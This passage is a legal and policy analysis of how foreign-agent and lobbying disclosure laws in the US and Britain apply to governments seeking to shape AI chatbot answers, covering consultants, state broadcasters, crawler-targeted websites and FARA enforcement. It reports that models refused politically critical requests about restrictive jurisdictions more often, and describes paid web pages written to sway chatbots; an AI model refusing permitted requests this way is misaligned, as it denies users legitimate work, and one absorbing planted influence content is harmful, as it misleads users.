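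Once registered, the consultant must file his contract and describe his political activities in detail. He may also have to file and label any memo or slides he sends the developer's staff, because the requirement covers printed matter and anything else likely to circulate among two or more people. If he makes his pitch only in conversation, there is nothing to label. FARA requires agents to identify themselves when they send material to Congress or a federal agency, and to give a congressional committee their latest registration statement when they testify. It has no equivalent rule for meetings with companies, so the developer's staff might have to search the department's database to learn whom the consultant works for.

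The LDA exemption can leave such meetings undisclosed when the client is not itself a government. Suppose a foreign foundation with some state funding hires the consultant to lobby Congress on AI policy and to meet developers. He registers under the LDA for the lobbying. If no foreign government or political party is the principal beneficiary, he can then claim the FARA exemption, which on its face covers all his work for the foundation. His LDA reports would cover his lobbying of federal officials, so the meetings with developers would not be disclosed under either law.

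The foundation's state funding would not necessarily rule out the LDA exemption. ICNL reports that in July 2025 the department allowed a foreign nonprofit partly funded by foreign governments to use the exemption if it filed a valid LDA registration. A consultant who met only developers couldn't use it, because the exemption requires actual lobbying activities.

### The licensed broadcaster and the state investor

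In the fifth test case, a developer pays a state-funded foreign broadcaster for its archive, which looks like ordinary trade. The U.S. Department of Justice explained in another advisory opinion that trade can count as "private" even if a foreign government owns the seller, provided the work doesn't directly promote that government's public or political interests. A state broadcaster may find it hard to meet that condition.

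The broadcaster's own staff are probably outside FARA if they negotiate the licence from abroad, so the exemption matters mainly when a US subsidiary or sales agent handles the deal. FARA.us describes a US television company, owned by a foreign state media group, that planned "non-political, cultural, and educational" programmes for diaspora audiences. The department required the company to register because the foreign government had said it used the group to attract investment and encourage people to move back. The subsidiary of a broadcaster with a similar mission would probably have to register too.

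The developer is probably not an agent, since it buys the archive for its own purposes, as a newspaper buys wire copy. It could become one if the licence required it to show users the broadcaster's articles or rank them above other sources. Those terms would resemble the airtime deal in *RM Broadcasting*.

Investment can also create an agency relationship. FARA.us summarises an opinion on a US film company in which the United Arab Emirates' ambassador planned to invest $200,000. He would have only a minority stake, but major decisions required every member's consent. The department found that this gave him "significant direction and control". It still granted the commercial exemption because the company would operate like an ordinary film studio and had said it would not promote the UAE.

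A foreign state fund with a similar veto over a US developer might therefore make the developer its agent, although the commercial exemption could still apply. State-backed funds invest in the largest developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's in September 2025. A shareholding alone doesn't show that the fund has a veto or has made any request about the model's answers.

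The Justice Department may soon change its rules on exemptions. Its rulemaking looked stalled in May 2026, but Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA* (2026) reports that it revived in August. The department said it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of its 2025 proposals, and that it expected to broaden exemptions that corporations and law firms rely on. But its recent opinions have been stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* finds that the department has refused the exemption for work "not serving predominantly a foreign interest" where foreign interests outweighed domestic ones.

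The table sets out what the public could find in US disclosure filings about each kind of approach.

| Who approaches the developer | Likely position under FARA | What the filings would show |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited diplomats in Washington | Exempt | Nothing |
| Ministry officials writing from home | Not acting within the United States | Nothing |
| A US consultant hired by a ministry | Must probably register | The contract, the fees and a description of the work |
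| A consultant for a foreign foundation who also lobbies Congress | May be exempt through the LDA | The lobbying, but not the meetings with developers |
| A state broadcaster's staff selling from abroad | Probably not acting within the United States | Nothing |
| A state broadcaster's US subsidiary | Must probably register | The subsidiary's owner, agreements and income |

### What governments have asked developers for

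The public record consists mostly of open complaints by officials and deals that both sides wanted to announce. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, investors, academics and civil society organisations, distinguishes binding law from looser forms of influence. Its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* lists investment, procurement and "informal" interventions, such as commercial diplomacy and jawboning (officials pressing a company without using legal powers). It describes informal interventions as often less transparent.

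In February 2024, a user posted an answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini, about whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini had replied that some experts described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, wrote on X that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

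American officials make similar complaints. FIRE, a US free speech group, describes a letter from Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, about a chatbot that had ranked Donald Trump poorly on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong and cited, among other things, Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He did not sue, but FIRE has no doubt that the threat put considerable pressure on the company.

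Some governments offer AI developers help instead of complaining. Iceland worked with OpenAI in 2023 to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and about 40 volunteers helped train the model by giving feedback. Few people would object to better Icelandic grammar, but another government could use the same kind of feedback to soften a model's criticism of it.

A chatbot adapted for one country raises a similar concern. In May 2025 OpenAI offered partner countries versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and cultures, under a programme that also asked those countries to invest in computing infrastructure. The public can learn from such an announcement that an adapted version is on offer, but not what the partner government may ask the chatbot to say about politics.

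### Legal orders at home and persuasion abroad

A government's order under its own law, for users in its own territory, differs from an embassy's request for a favour. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A court order has a stated legal basis. The company may be able to appeal, and it can often comply by withholding the material only in that country. FARA has little to do with such orders, because a government enforcing its law at home needs no agent in the United States. The embassy in the third test case cites no law that binds the developer, and it wants the answer changed for users everywhere.

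An embassy may combine the two by mentioning that its government is drafting licensing rules for chatbots. A developer may find it cheaper to make one model cautious everywhere than to maintain a version for each country. Restrictive laws could then affect users in other countries.

Work by the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on content moderation, provides some evidence of that pattern. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that models refused 34 percent of requests for politically critical material about restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14 percent for permissive ones. In one example reported in the Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's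 crown prince or China's leader.

These refusals don't show that any government made a request. Training on censored text may have made the models cautious, or the developers may have been worried about local law. Asking a chatbot why it refused doesn't settle the question, because models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, as the Oversight Board warns. Testing can reveal a slant, but someone who knows about a private request has to disclose it for others to learn of it.

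### Freedom-of-information requests to sixteen agencies

The Oversight Board tried to get that information from governments. Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, a commentary published on December 8. The board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies: six in Brazil, four each in India and the United Kingdom, and one each in Germany and South Africa. It chose countries that have workable information laws and whose governments often ask social media companies to remove content or hand over user data.

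The board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or chatbots' responses, to have a model produce or withhold specific information, or to have it promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal basis and examples. It received none of the requested information. Twelve agencies said they had no such information or no relevant policy. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the request would cost too much to answer, and didn't reply after the board narrowed the request. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of the information. South Africa's communications department gave no formal response.

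India's Election Commission refused, citing commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and upheld its refusal on appeal. Its use of these exemptions suggests it had something to withhold, though agencies sometimes cite exemptions without searching their files.

The twelve replies of "no information" may be true. But the board wrote mainly to police forces, regulators, prosecutors, and ministries for home affairs and technology, and its list includes no foreign ministry. A complaint about how a chatbot describes a border would more likely come from a foreign ministry or an embassy. A request made by phone or on social media may also leave no document for an agency to find. It is therefore hard to judge from these replies how often governments approach developers, but they are good evidence that the public can't easily find out.

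Company reports and policies don't show which government objected to which answer. Asare-Kyei notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also has a published policy on requests to remove or restrict content, under which it may tell users about them.

Demands for user data are easier to trace than informal requests because they often go through a court. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion of one such case, in which US investigators sought to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts he had shared with an undercover FBI officer. Scholars could analyse the case because they could read the legal demand. A polite email from an embassy creates no comparable public record, and the developer has little reason to publish it, since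 doing so might offend a government that controls access to a market or suggest to users that the chatbot's answers are negotiable.

### The two lobbying bills

Senators Chuck Grassley and Gary Peters reintroduced two bills in March 2025 that would make it clearer when a foreign government is behind US lobbying. Both had passed the Senate in the two previous Congresses but struggled in the House. A Senate committee approved them unanimously on July 30, 2025, according to Inside Political Law, a Covington blog.

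The Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act deals with governments that work through other organisations. As the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress' Continued Focus on the Administration and Enforcement of FARA* (2025), lobbyists must already name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to their lobbying. The bill would also make them name any foreign government or party that takes part in directing, planning, supervising or controlling the lobbying, even if it pays nothing.

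The Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act would make each LDA registrant state whether it is relying on the LDA exemption from FARA. Inside Political Law objects that this would force lobbyists to take a public position on whether FARA applies to them, which is often unclear.

Neither bill would change the definition of a lobbying contact, so a meeting with a developer would still not count as one. If a foreign ministry secretly planned a trade association's approach to both Congress and a developer, the first bill would reveal the ministry's role in lobbying Congress but not its interest in the chatbot. The second bill could help a little with the foundation's consultant, because his statement that he relied on the exemption would give the Justice Department a reason to ask what else he did for his client.

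### What a definition covering developers would have to say

Congress could amend the LDA to count contacts with AI developers as lobbying contacts, but the rest of its definition would not fit. The definition covers only contacts about federal business, so Congress would also have to add the content of a model's answers to the list of subjects. The thresholds for contacts and time would be a problem too, because a single call to the right engineer might change a chatbot's answers and still fall below them. And because the LDA also applies to American clients, the new duty would cover a US charity that paid someone to get an error about its work corrected.

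FARA is a better place for the change because it already deals specifically with foreign principals. The amendment could extend the definition of "political activities" to any communication with a developer's staff or contractors that is meant to change how a model treats a foreign government, its territory, leaders or policies. Contractors should be included because outside firms often recruit the people who rate a model's answers. The wording should also cover requests about training data, search sources, rating instructions and the chatbot's standing instructions. Otherwise, a consultant could avoid the rule by asking for a preferred source without mentioning any particular answer. The amendment would also settle whether one company counts as a section of the public.

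Such a broad definition needs exceptions for contacts that aren't meant to influence public opinion, such as when a ministry's agent buys chatbot subscriptions or reports a software fault. Reports of factual errors are harder to classify, because "your map is wrong" can be a plain correction or one side of a border dispute. An exception for corrections would let the agent decide which it was, so it would be safer to require disclosure of both and let readers judge. The filing should include the developer's name, the date, what the agent asked for and copies of any written correspondence.

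Even this definition would leave the embassy request undisclosed unless Congress also narrowed the exemption for diplomats, which would invite other countries to impose similar rules on American diplomats. The definition also would not cover a ministry official who emailed the developer from their own country. To make those requests public, Congress would have to put the disclosure duty on the developer that receives them, for example by requiring it to keep a public log.

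## How US foreign agent law has been enforced

If a firm does not register and label its web pages as required, the Justice Department can write to the firm, ask a court for an order, or prosecute. The department brought very few criminal cases from the late 1960s until 2017, then prosecuted more often for several years. Since February 2025, its policy has been to reserve criminal charges for conduct that resembles spying.

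### Between a letter and a prosecution

The FARA Unit, a small office in the Justice Department's National Security Division, looks for unregistered agents by reading publications, websites and lobbying filings. When it finds a likely one, it sends a letter of inquiry that explains the law and asks for information. According to the department's inspector general in *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016), the unit sent about 130 of these letters in ten years. Thirty-eight recipients had to register, and did so.

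The recipient doesn't have to answer. The unit can inspect the books of registered agents, and did so 87 times between 2008 and 2014, but it can't demand documents or testimony from someone who never registered. If it gets no reply, or one that looks false, it refers the matter to the FBI.

The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, a federal court order for someone to register or stop working for the foreign principal. The unit's staff told the auditors that to seek one they would need specific evidence of foreign direction and a flat refusal to register, and that they seldom had either. When the auditors reported in 2016, the department had not sought an injunction since 1991.

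Wilful failure to register under FARA is a crime that carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Some lesser offences, such as leaving off the required label, carry up to six months. But FARA has no civil fines for minor violations. A firm that registers a year late and cooperates usually pays nothing, and the FARA unit told the auditors that it would rather have a complete filing late than an incomplete one on time. The department can therefore send a letter, which the recipient can ignore; file a lawsuit, for which it rarely has the evidence; or prosecute, in which case it must prove what the agent knew about the law.

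FBI agents complained to the auditors that the National Security Division was slow and reluctant to approve FARA charges. The division replied that it approved them when it had proof of wilfulness, and that the law's main purpose was to get people to register. The auditors couldn't resolve the disagreement because the division didn't count the cases it had turned down.

### The record in numbers

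From 1966 to 2015 the Justice Department brought seven criminal cases under FARA. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges, two in guilty pleas to other charges and two in dismissals. During the Second World War, prosecutors brought 19 cases against 61 people and organisations and convicted 36 of them, according to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale.

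The auditors also examined the files of 78 registered agents.

| What the auditors checked | Number checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| New registrations | 13 | 8 arrived late, by 7 to 343 days |
| Six-monthly statements | 78 agents | 39 agents had filed at least one late or not at all |
| New contracts of registered agents | 86 | 49 arrived late |
| Informational materials with a known date | 457 | 278 missed the 48-hour deadline |
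| Informational materials | 498 | 234 lacked the required label |

The auditors chose agents they considered risky, so the rates may overstate the problem. (The last two rows also leave out one agent that had sent in 780 items, mostly in monthly batches.) Still, the audited agents had registered and knew the rules, yet nearly half of their material carried no label.

Enforcement increased with Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Barry counts seven people charged under FARA in its wake. Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and his colleague Richard Gates pleaded guilty over their work for Ukraine's government. Later cases had mixed results. A jury acquitted Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, of misleading investigators about his own work for Ukraine. Another jury convicted Bijan Rafiekian over a campaign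 for Turkey. A judge threw out that verdict and an appeals court restored it, but the Justice Department dropped the charges in 2023. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, and an associate over a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company.

The longest sentences went to people who had also committed other crimes. Prakazrel Michel, a musician who had also funnelled foreign money into the 2012 presidential election, received 14 years. People whose offence was mainly undisclosed publishing have fared much better, as these cases from FARA.us's list show.

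| Defendant | Published material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Patten, 2018 | Opinion articles for the US press on behalf of a Ukrainian oligarch, alongside lobbying | Guilty plea, three years' probation and a $5,000 fine |
| Kaveh Afrasiabi, 2021 | Articles and television appearances, allegedly for Iran | Pardon in a prisoner exchange |
| Barry Bennett and Douglas Watts, 2024 | Social media posts, articles and a documentary series attacking Saudi Arabia | Deferred prosecution, with fines of $100,000 and $25,000 |
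| Pierre Girgis, 2024 | Unlabelled material for Egypt | Guilty plea to a labelling misdemeanour |

Bennett's firm had registered its work for Qatar's embassy, but it ran the $773,000 campaign against Saudi Arabia through a separate company, Yemen Watch, which it left out of its filings. A registered agent could hide a set of websites in the same way.

The number of active registrants also rose, from 346 in 2015 to 595 in 2025, and the number of foreign principals rose from 545 to 972, according to Barry's count from the department's database. The prosecutions probably contributed, but foreign clients may also have hired more American firms, and the department had interpreted the law broadly in its advisory opinions. Saul Ewing found that registrations rose slightly from 2024 to 2025 even though the department had stopped stressing prosecution. None of these figures measures how many agents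 should have registered but did not. *Data, Disclosure, and Discrepancies*, by Anderson, Blahuta and colleagues, counts 2,308 agents who have registered since 2001 and lists reliance on self-reporting among the law's main weaknesses.

### RT America and RM Broadcasting

In 2017 the department pressed T&R Productions, the US company that made programmes for the Russian state broadcaster RT, to register, which it did that November. RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, said it had preferred registration to a criminal case. RT kept broadcasting in the United States until 2022, when distributors dropped it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

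The Justice Department told RM Broadcasting, a Florida reseller of radio airtime, to register because it supplied a Washington-area station's airtime to Sputnik, a Russian state radio service. The company sued, asking a federal judge to declare that it didn't have to. The department in turn asked for an order requiring the company to register and won it in 2019 without a trial, because the contract between RM Broadcasting and the Russian side already set out who controlled the programmes.

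Both companies were easy to find because they had American addresses and openly carried a state broadcaster's output, so the only dispute was over what the law required. The same approach should work against a state broadcaster's US subsidiary that licenses an archive to an AI developer, but it is much less useful when the content appears under someone else's name.

### Tenet Media

In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged two RT employees in Moscow over "funding and directing" a Tennessee company that published pro-Russia propaganda, according to the title of FARA.us' *Two Employees of Russian State-Controlled Media Outlet Indicted*. Press reports soon identified the company as Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known conservative commentators.

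The indictment alleged that RT had sent the company nearly $10 million through foreign shell companies. The commentators were told that the money came from a rich European named Eduard Grigoriann, who prosecutors said did not exist. The company's founders allegedly knew that their backers were Russian and called them "the Russians" in private messages. Prosecutors charged the two RT employees with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. They did not charge the founders or the commentators in that indictment, and several commentators said that RT had deceived them.

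Viewers had little chance of detecting the arrangement. Much of the material covered familiar American debates, such as those over immigration and inflation, and the presenters already held the kind of views they expressed. The evidence was in bank transfers and private messages, which outside researchers couldn't obtain.

An operation aimed at chatbots could hire freelance writers through a similar company. The writers might never learn who the client was, and their pages, like Tenet's videos, would carry no warning of foreign backing for a crawler to detect. Prosecutors also brought the Tenet case only after the company had been publishing for months, and US police could not arrest the two people charged.

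### *Attorney General v. Wynn*

In May 2022 the department sued Steve Wynn, a former casino owner, to make him register. It said that in 2017, at a Chinese security official's request, he had asked President Trump to send home a Chinese businessman who had sought asylum. Wynn denied having been China's agent. According to Barry, this was the department's first civil enforcement case of its kind in more than thirty years.

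The judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether Wynn had been an agent. The department itself said his work had ended in 2017. In *United States v. McGoff*, a 1987 criminal case, the federal appeals court in Washington had held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops acting for the foreign principal. FARA also provides that an agent must still file for the period of the relationship after it ends, but the judge considered himself bound by *McGoff*. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024 and declined that December to rehear the case. Courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow the ruling, though the law firm Saul Ewing expects it to be influential.

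The ruling still allows prosecution for up to five years after the agent's last act. King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century* notes that the Justice Department charged three other people from the same investigation. But a civil case cannot force someone to disclose the work if they end it before a court acts, even if the department has been sending them letters for years.

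A court following *Wynn* could not order a firm to register once it had stopped acting for a foreign ministry, so a firm on a short publishing contract could easily avoid such an order. It could publish several thousand pages for the ministry in six months, then close the account and leave the pages online, where chatbots would still cite them.

### The February 2025 memo and enforcement since

On February 5, 2025, her first day in office, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA and 18 U.S.C. § 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". Section 951 is a separate law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. Bondi also told the FARA Unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated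 covert influence operations.

The memo therefore shifted enforcement to the weaker, civil part of the law, which relies on letters and injunctions. *Wynn* had just ruled out injunctions for work that had already ended.

Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that most public enforcement that year continued cases begun under the previous administration, and Saul Ewing counted no significant new prosecutions. In August 2025 a court granted the Justice Department's request, prompted by the memo, to drop its foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar. President Trump later pardoned him on the remaining charges. In December a jury deadlocked in the trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to two New York governors who was accused of acting for China. The government plans to retry her in January 2027. In February 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the indictment of Sue Mi Terry,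 a former CIA analyst accused of working for South Korea, but the department later deferred her prosecution, according to FARA.us.

Lawyers disagree about whether FARA enforcement is becoming more aggressive. Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, cite Rivera's conviction, Michel's sentence and a guilty plea by a California mayor as signs that it is. But the cases against Rivera and Michel predate the memo. After the department issued a public warning in September 2026, the law firm Wiley published an alert, *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, that described criminal enforcement as "relatively quiet since last year". Wiley's description fits the list of new cases better. In September 2025 a presidential memorandum directed terrorism investigators to look for FARA violations among groups they link to political violence, but as of May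 2026 Saul Ewing knew of no resulting prosecutions.

Most of the new charges concern conduct that resembles spying. In November 2026 a grand jury indicted a Russian man for allegedly conducting surveillance on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026). The case of Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, is the exception because it concerned a website.

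### What proved Chinese direction of a news site

Wang and her then fiancé ran U.S. News Center, a site billed as a news source for Chinese Americans. The Justice Department's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged with Acting as Illegal Agent* quotes messages that linked the site to Beijing. In June 2021 a Chinese official sent her and others an essay denying forced labour in Xinjiang. She posted it within minutes and sent back the link. Two months later she edited an article at an official's request, sent a screenshot showing 15,128 views, and replied "Thank you leader" when the official praised her.

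Investigators needed the messages because Americans are free to run a website that agrees with Beijing. The messages showed that officials chose the text, asked for changes and received reports on the results. Wang admitted that she had neither notified the Attorney General nor told readers where the articles came from. 10News reported that she pleaded guilty to violating § 951, which carries up to ten years in prison. The case suggests that the memo still allows charges over web content when officials give direct orders, particularly as Wang had also dealt with a senior figure in Chinese intelligence. A US firm with an ordinary marketing contract from a foreign ministry is a less likely target.

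For content aimed at models, the equivalent evidence would be a list of questions the client wants chatbots to answer differently, drafts with a ministry's comments, or monthly reports on how often chatbots cite the pages. A phrase like Clock Tower X's "GPT framing results" in an undisclosed contract would also be strong evidence. Similar wording on several sites would not be enough, because people copy articles and AI tools produce similar text for unrelated users.

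Prosecutors need further evidence to prove wilfulness. Patten could hardly plead ignorance, because he had registered for another client and had asked the oligarch whether he should register for him too. Rivera and his associate used coded messages, according to prosecutors. Shell companies and invented investors also suggest wilfulness, though they might instead be meant to hide tax fraud. A firm that carries on unchanged after receiving a letter of inquiry can no longer say it had never heard of FARA. It could still argue that it honestly thought text written for crawlers fell outside the law, and no court has yet rejected that argument.

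### Finding an operation that nobody has registered

Investigators have to find the sites before they can look for messages. The FARA Unit's routine searches work well for finding lobbyists and public relations firms, which advertise their services and appear in news reports, but poorly for finding anonymous websites. Few people visit pages written for chatbots, so few complain about them, and the unit cannot send a letter of inquiry unless it can identify a recipient.

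The first lead is more likely to come from outside the government. A developer may notice that its chatbot keeps citing a group of new sites with similar text, or a security firm may find them, as VisionHeight did with the fake local news sites. Investigators could then look for shared hosting accounts, payments or analytics codes. Private companies hold most of those records, and the FARA Unit can't compel their release. The FBI can obtain them with a grand jury subpoena, but only in a criminal investigation, which prosecutors have less reason to open if the memo rules out charges.

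A former employee, a bank's report of a suspicious transfer or a document leaked abroad might reveal the sponsor faster. Developers could also help by preserving logs of which pages a chatbot retrieved and when. Those logs would show that the pages had reached users, though they wouldn't identify the sponsor.

### What delay costs

Foreign agent cases are slow. The Justice Department sued Wynn about five years after his meetings with the President. Wang worked for Chinese officials from late 2020 through 2022, and prosecutors announced the charge in May 2026. Rivera signed his Venezuelan contract in 2017, and a jury convicted him nine years later.

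Disclosure that late does little good for a chatbot that searches the web, because users have already read the answers and the client's dispute may be over. But the text may still be in training archives. A site that stays up for three years can appear in dozens of Common Crawl's monthly crawls, and a court order to label the site today does not change those copies.

How much damage this does is still unknown, and finding out gets more expensive over time. To measure the pages' effect after training a model on them, a developer would have to train another model without them, which is very expensive for a large model.

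Late disclosure is more useful for web pages than for private meetings. If an agent lists its web addresses late, developers can still remove those pages from old crawls before they train the next model, and researchers can search existing data for them. Quick filing would be better, but the FARA Unit told the auditors that the 48-hour rule was outdated and that agents should submit their materials every six months. That would reduce the unit's paperwork considerably, but developers could collect several new crawls before the first list of pages arrived.

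### Civil investigative demands

A civil investigative demand would let the Justice Department require documents, written answers or testimony without opening a criminal case. The department asked Congress for this power in 1991 and 1999, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, recommended it in 2008. Congress had still not granted it when the department's Inspector General reported in 2016. The department's foreign agent registration unit told the Inspector General's auditors that it struggled most with think tanks, campus groups, foreign media and other organisations that take foreign money and say they act independently.

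This change would help most with investigations of web content. A demand to a search optimisation firm could produce the client's instructions and the invoices, which together would answer most questions about whether the firm acted as the client's agent. Congress would have to let the department send demands to third parties such as domain registrars, web hosts and payment companies, since the department can't identify the operator of an anonymous site. Even then, investigators might trace the site only as far as a foreign shell company.

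The power could also be abused. A demand to a news site or a research institute could expose its sources and drafts, and the cost of answering might frighten a small organisation that has done nothing wrong. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General supported the idea only with "rigorous controls and oversight". The department should at least need a judge's approval before it seeks editorial material.

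### Civil fines

Fines would let the department respond to violations that don't deserve prison. In the 1990s it twice sought the power to fine late filers and failed both times. By 2016 the unit's staff doubted the idea because they thought fining people for lateness would discourage them from coming forward.

That worry is reasonable for a firm that registers three weeks late on its own initiative, but less persuasive for one that ignores a letter. The law could give voluntary filers a grace period and impose a rising fine on everyone else. Congress could also draft the fines so that the department would not have to prove wilfulness.

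Several states' new registration laws offer models for enforcement. Nebraska sets a civil penalty of up to $50,000, and Arkansas sets one of $500, or $2,000 for a wilful violation, according to Saul Ewing. The Texas law covers only direct contact with state officials, but it allows a penalty of $10,000 for each violation plus whatever the agent earned from the work. The Texas formula suits large publishing contracts best, because a firm that receives $4.5 million a month, as Clock Tower X's June contract provides, would treat a $500 fine as a minor expense but would have no reason to hide its work if it had to give up the fee. Arkansas also lets anyone file a complaint, so researchers who find a suspicious network could submit their evidence there. But these state laws apply mainly to countries that officials list as hostile, so they would not reach a firm working for Israel.

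### Retroactive registration

The Foreign Agents Transparency Act would undo the effect of *Wynn*. Senators Grassley and Peters introduced it in March 2025, and a House version followed. Wiley's *Closing the FARA Retroactive Registration Loophole* (2025) explains that the bill would let the Justice Department order people to register after their work for a foreign principal had ended. The bill would cover anyone who was an agent on or after the date of its enactment or in the five years before it. An earlier bill with no time limit died in committee. JD Supra's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* reported in early 2026 that most pending FARA bills, including those on retroactive registration, had made little progress.

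The bill would remove a firm's incentive to stall until its contract ends. It would also help with training data, because the department could demand disclosure of a finished campaign whose pages remain in the archives. For the disclosure to help in this way, the firm would have to file its web pages as data, as current agents should, and include copies of any pages it has since deleted.

The bill would not help the department find an unregistered agent or obtain its records. FARA requires registered agents to keep records for three years after the work ends, but a firm that never registered may have kept nothing. By the time an order arrived, the firm might be unable to list its own pages, and investigators would have to reconstruct the list from Common Crawl.

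## Disclosure regimes outside the United States

Australia, Britain, Canada and France have opened registers of foreign influence since 2018, and the European Union is negotiating common rules for its members. Like FARA, these laws require people who work for a foreign government to report who directs them, but most cover less activity. FARA applies to attempts to influence the American public about a foreign government's interests, even when no American decision is involved. The newer laws generally apply only to work aimed at the host country's politics, such as an election, a bill or a government decision.

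This limit excludes a lot of content aimed at models. Suppose a foreign ministry wants chatbots to use its preferred name for a disputed province, and pays a firm to publish hundreds of pages that use it. A firm in Ohio would have to register under FARA, but a firm in Leeds probably wouldn't have to register under Britain's ordinary rules if the ministry only wanted to persuade general readers and wasn't trying to influence a British decision.

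### Britain's general tier and its exception for labels

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, set out in the National Security Act 2023, came into force on July 1, 2025 and has two tiers. According to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, the general tier applies to anyone whom a foreign power instructs to carry out or arrange "political influence activities" in the United Kingdom. A foreign power is a government, one of its agencies or a governing party, so a private foreign company does not count.

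The Act lists three kinds of activity: communicating with ministers, members of Parliament and certain other officials; making a "public communication"; and handing out money, goods or services. Each counts only if one of its purposes is to influence a British election or referendum, a government decision, a political party's proceedings or a member of a British legislature. A public communication includes publishing material and producing it for someone else to publish. The definition covers web pages and doesn't require a human audience, so a firm could not escape it by saying it wrote for crawlers.

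The British Act excludes a public communication if it is reasonably clear from the communication that it comes from a foreign power or was made at its direction. A firm that honestly labels its pages therefore does not have to register for publishing them, whereas FARA requires a publisher both to register and to label its pages.

The exception makes sense for a leaflet or a television advertisement, whose readers and viewers can see who is behind it. It works badly for pages that people mostly encounter through chatbots, because those people may never see the label. A court might hold that a line in the footer isn't "reasonably clear", but the statute's wording applies to the page, not to a chatbot's later answers based on it.

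The exception also deprives the public of the information in the filings. If Clock Tower X had published labelled pages about British policy from an office in London, it might never have had to reveal its fees or its promise of "GPT framing results". But the British rule gives firms a strong reason to label their pages, whereas the US auditors found no label on nearly half the material they checked from registered agents. The Home Office could keep that incentive and reduce the damage by accepting only labels that appear at the top of the page and that both people and software can read.

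Under the British scheme, the person who deals with the foreign power must register, even if that person only arranges for others to do the work. If Havas had hired a British web firm on Israel's behalf, Havas would have had to register the arrangement, whereas FARA can require the web firm to register as well.

Diplomats are exempt, as are officials who act openly for their own government. Lawyers' work is also exempt, as are recognised news publishers in the general tier. Anyone else must register within 28 days and can face up to two years in prison for failing to do so.

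Britain's public register of foreign influence had 11 entries on March 5, 2026, eight months after the scheme began, according to a ministerial answer republished by the website Parallel Parliament (*Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, 2026). FARA had 595 active registrants in 2025. The gap partly reflects Washington's much larger lobbying industry, FARA's age and its coverage of private foreign clients. Some British arrangements may also have been kept off the public register for safety reasons. Even without these differences, the British number would be hard to interpret. A firm that labels its material can comply without registering, so the register could be short whether everyone obeyed the law or most people ignored it.

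Ministers have given no figures for enforcement. When asked in April 2026 how many breaches had led to prosecution, the minister Dan Jarvis pointed to a future annual report, according to Parallel Parliament. That report is to include the numbers of registrations in both tiers, information notices (formal demands for information), charges and convictions. In June he said that the government referred cases to the police "where appropriate".

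### Britain's enhanced tier for named states

Whether the enhanced tier applies depends on who the client is. Anyone instructed by a specified foreign power or organisation to carry out "relevant activities" in Britain must register, and the Act treats all activities as relevant by default. A specified organisation must also register its own activities in Britain. The tier exempts diplomats but has no exemption for labelled material. The maximum prison sentence is five years.

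This tier is the only part of any regime described here that clearly covers private contact with a developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If a Russian ministry sent a British consultant to persuade its staff to treat the ministry's publications as reliable, the consultant would have to register before the meeting. The consultant could not avoid this by arguing that the staff were not public officials, or that the people in one office were not a section of the public. The tier would also cover someone who recruited sympathetic raters for a chatbot on Iran's instructions, an activity that is awkward to fit into FARA.

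But the public might never see the registration. The government publishes enhanced-tier entries only if they concern political influence activities, and may withhold even those for reasons of safety or national interest. A private meeting with a developer isn't on the general tier's list of political influence activities, so the entry would probably stay secret. The Home Office would know about the consultant, but the developer and the chatbot's users could not find out by searching the register.

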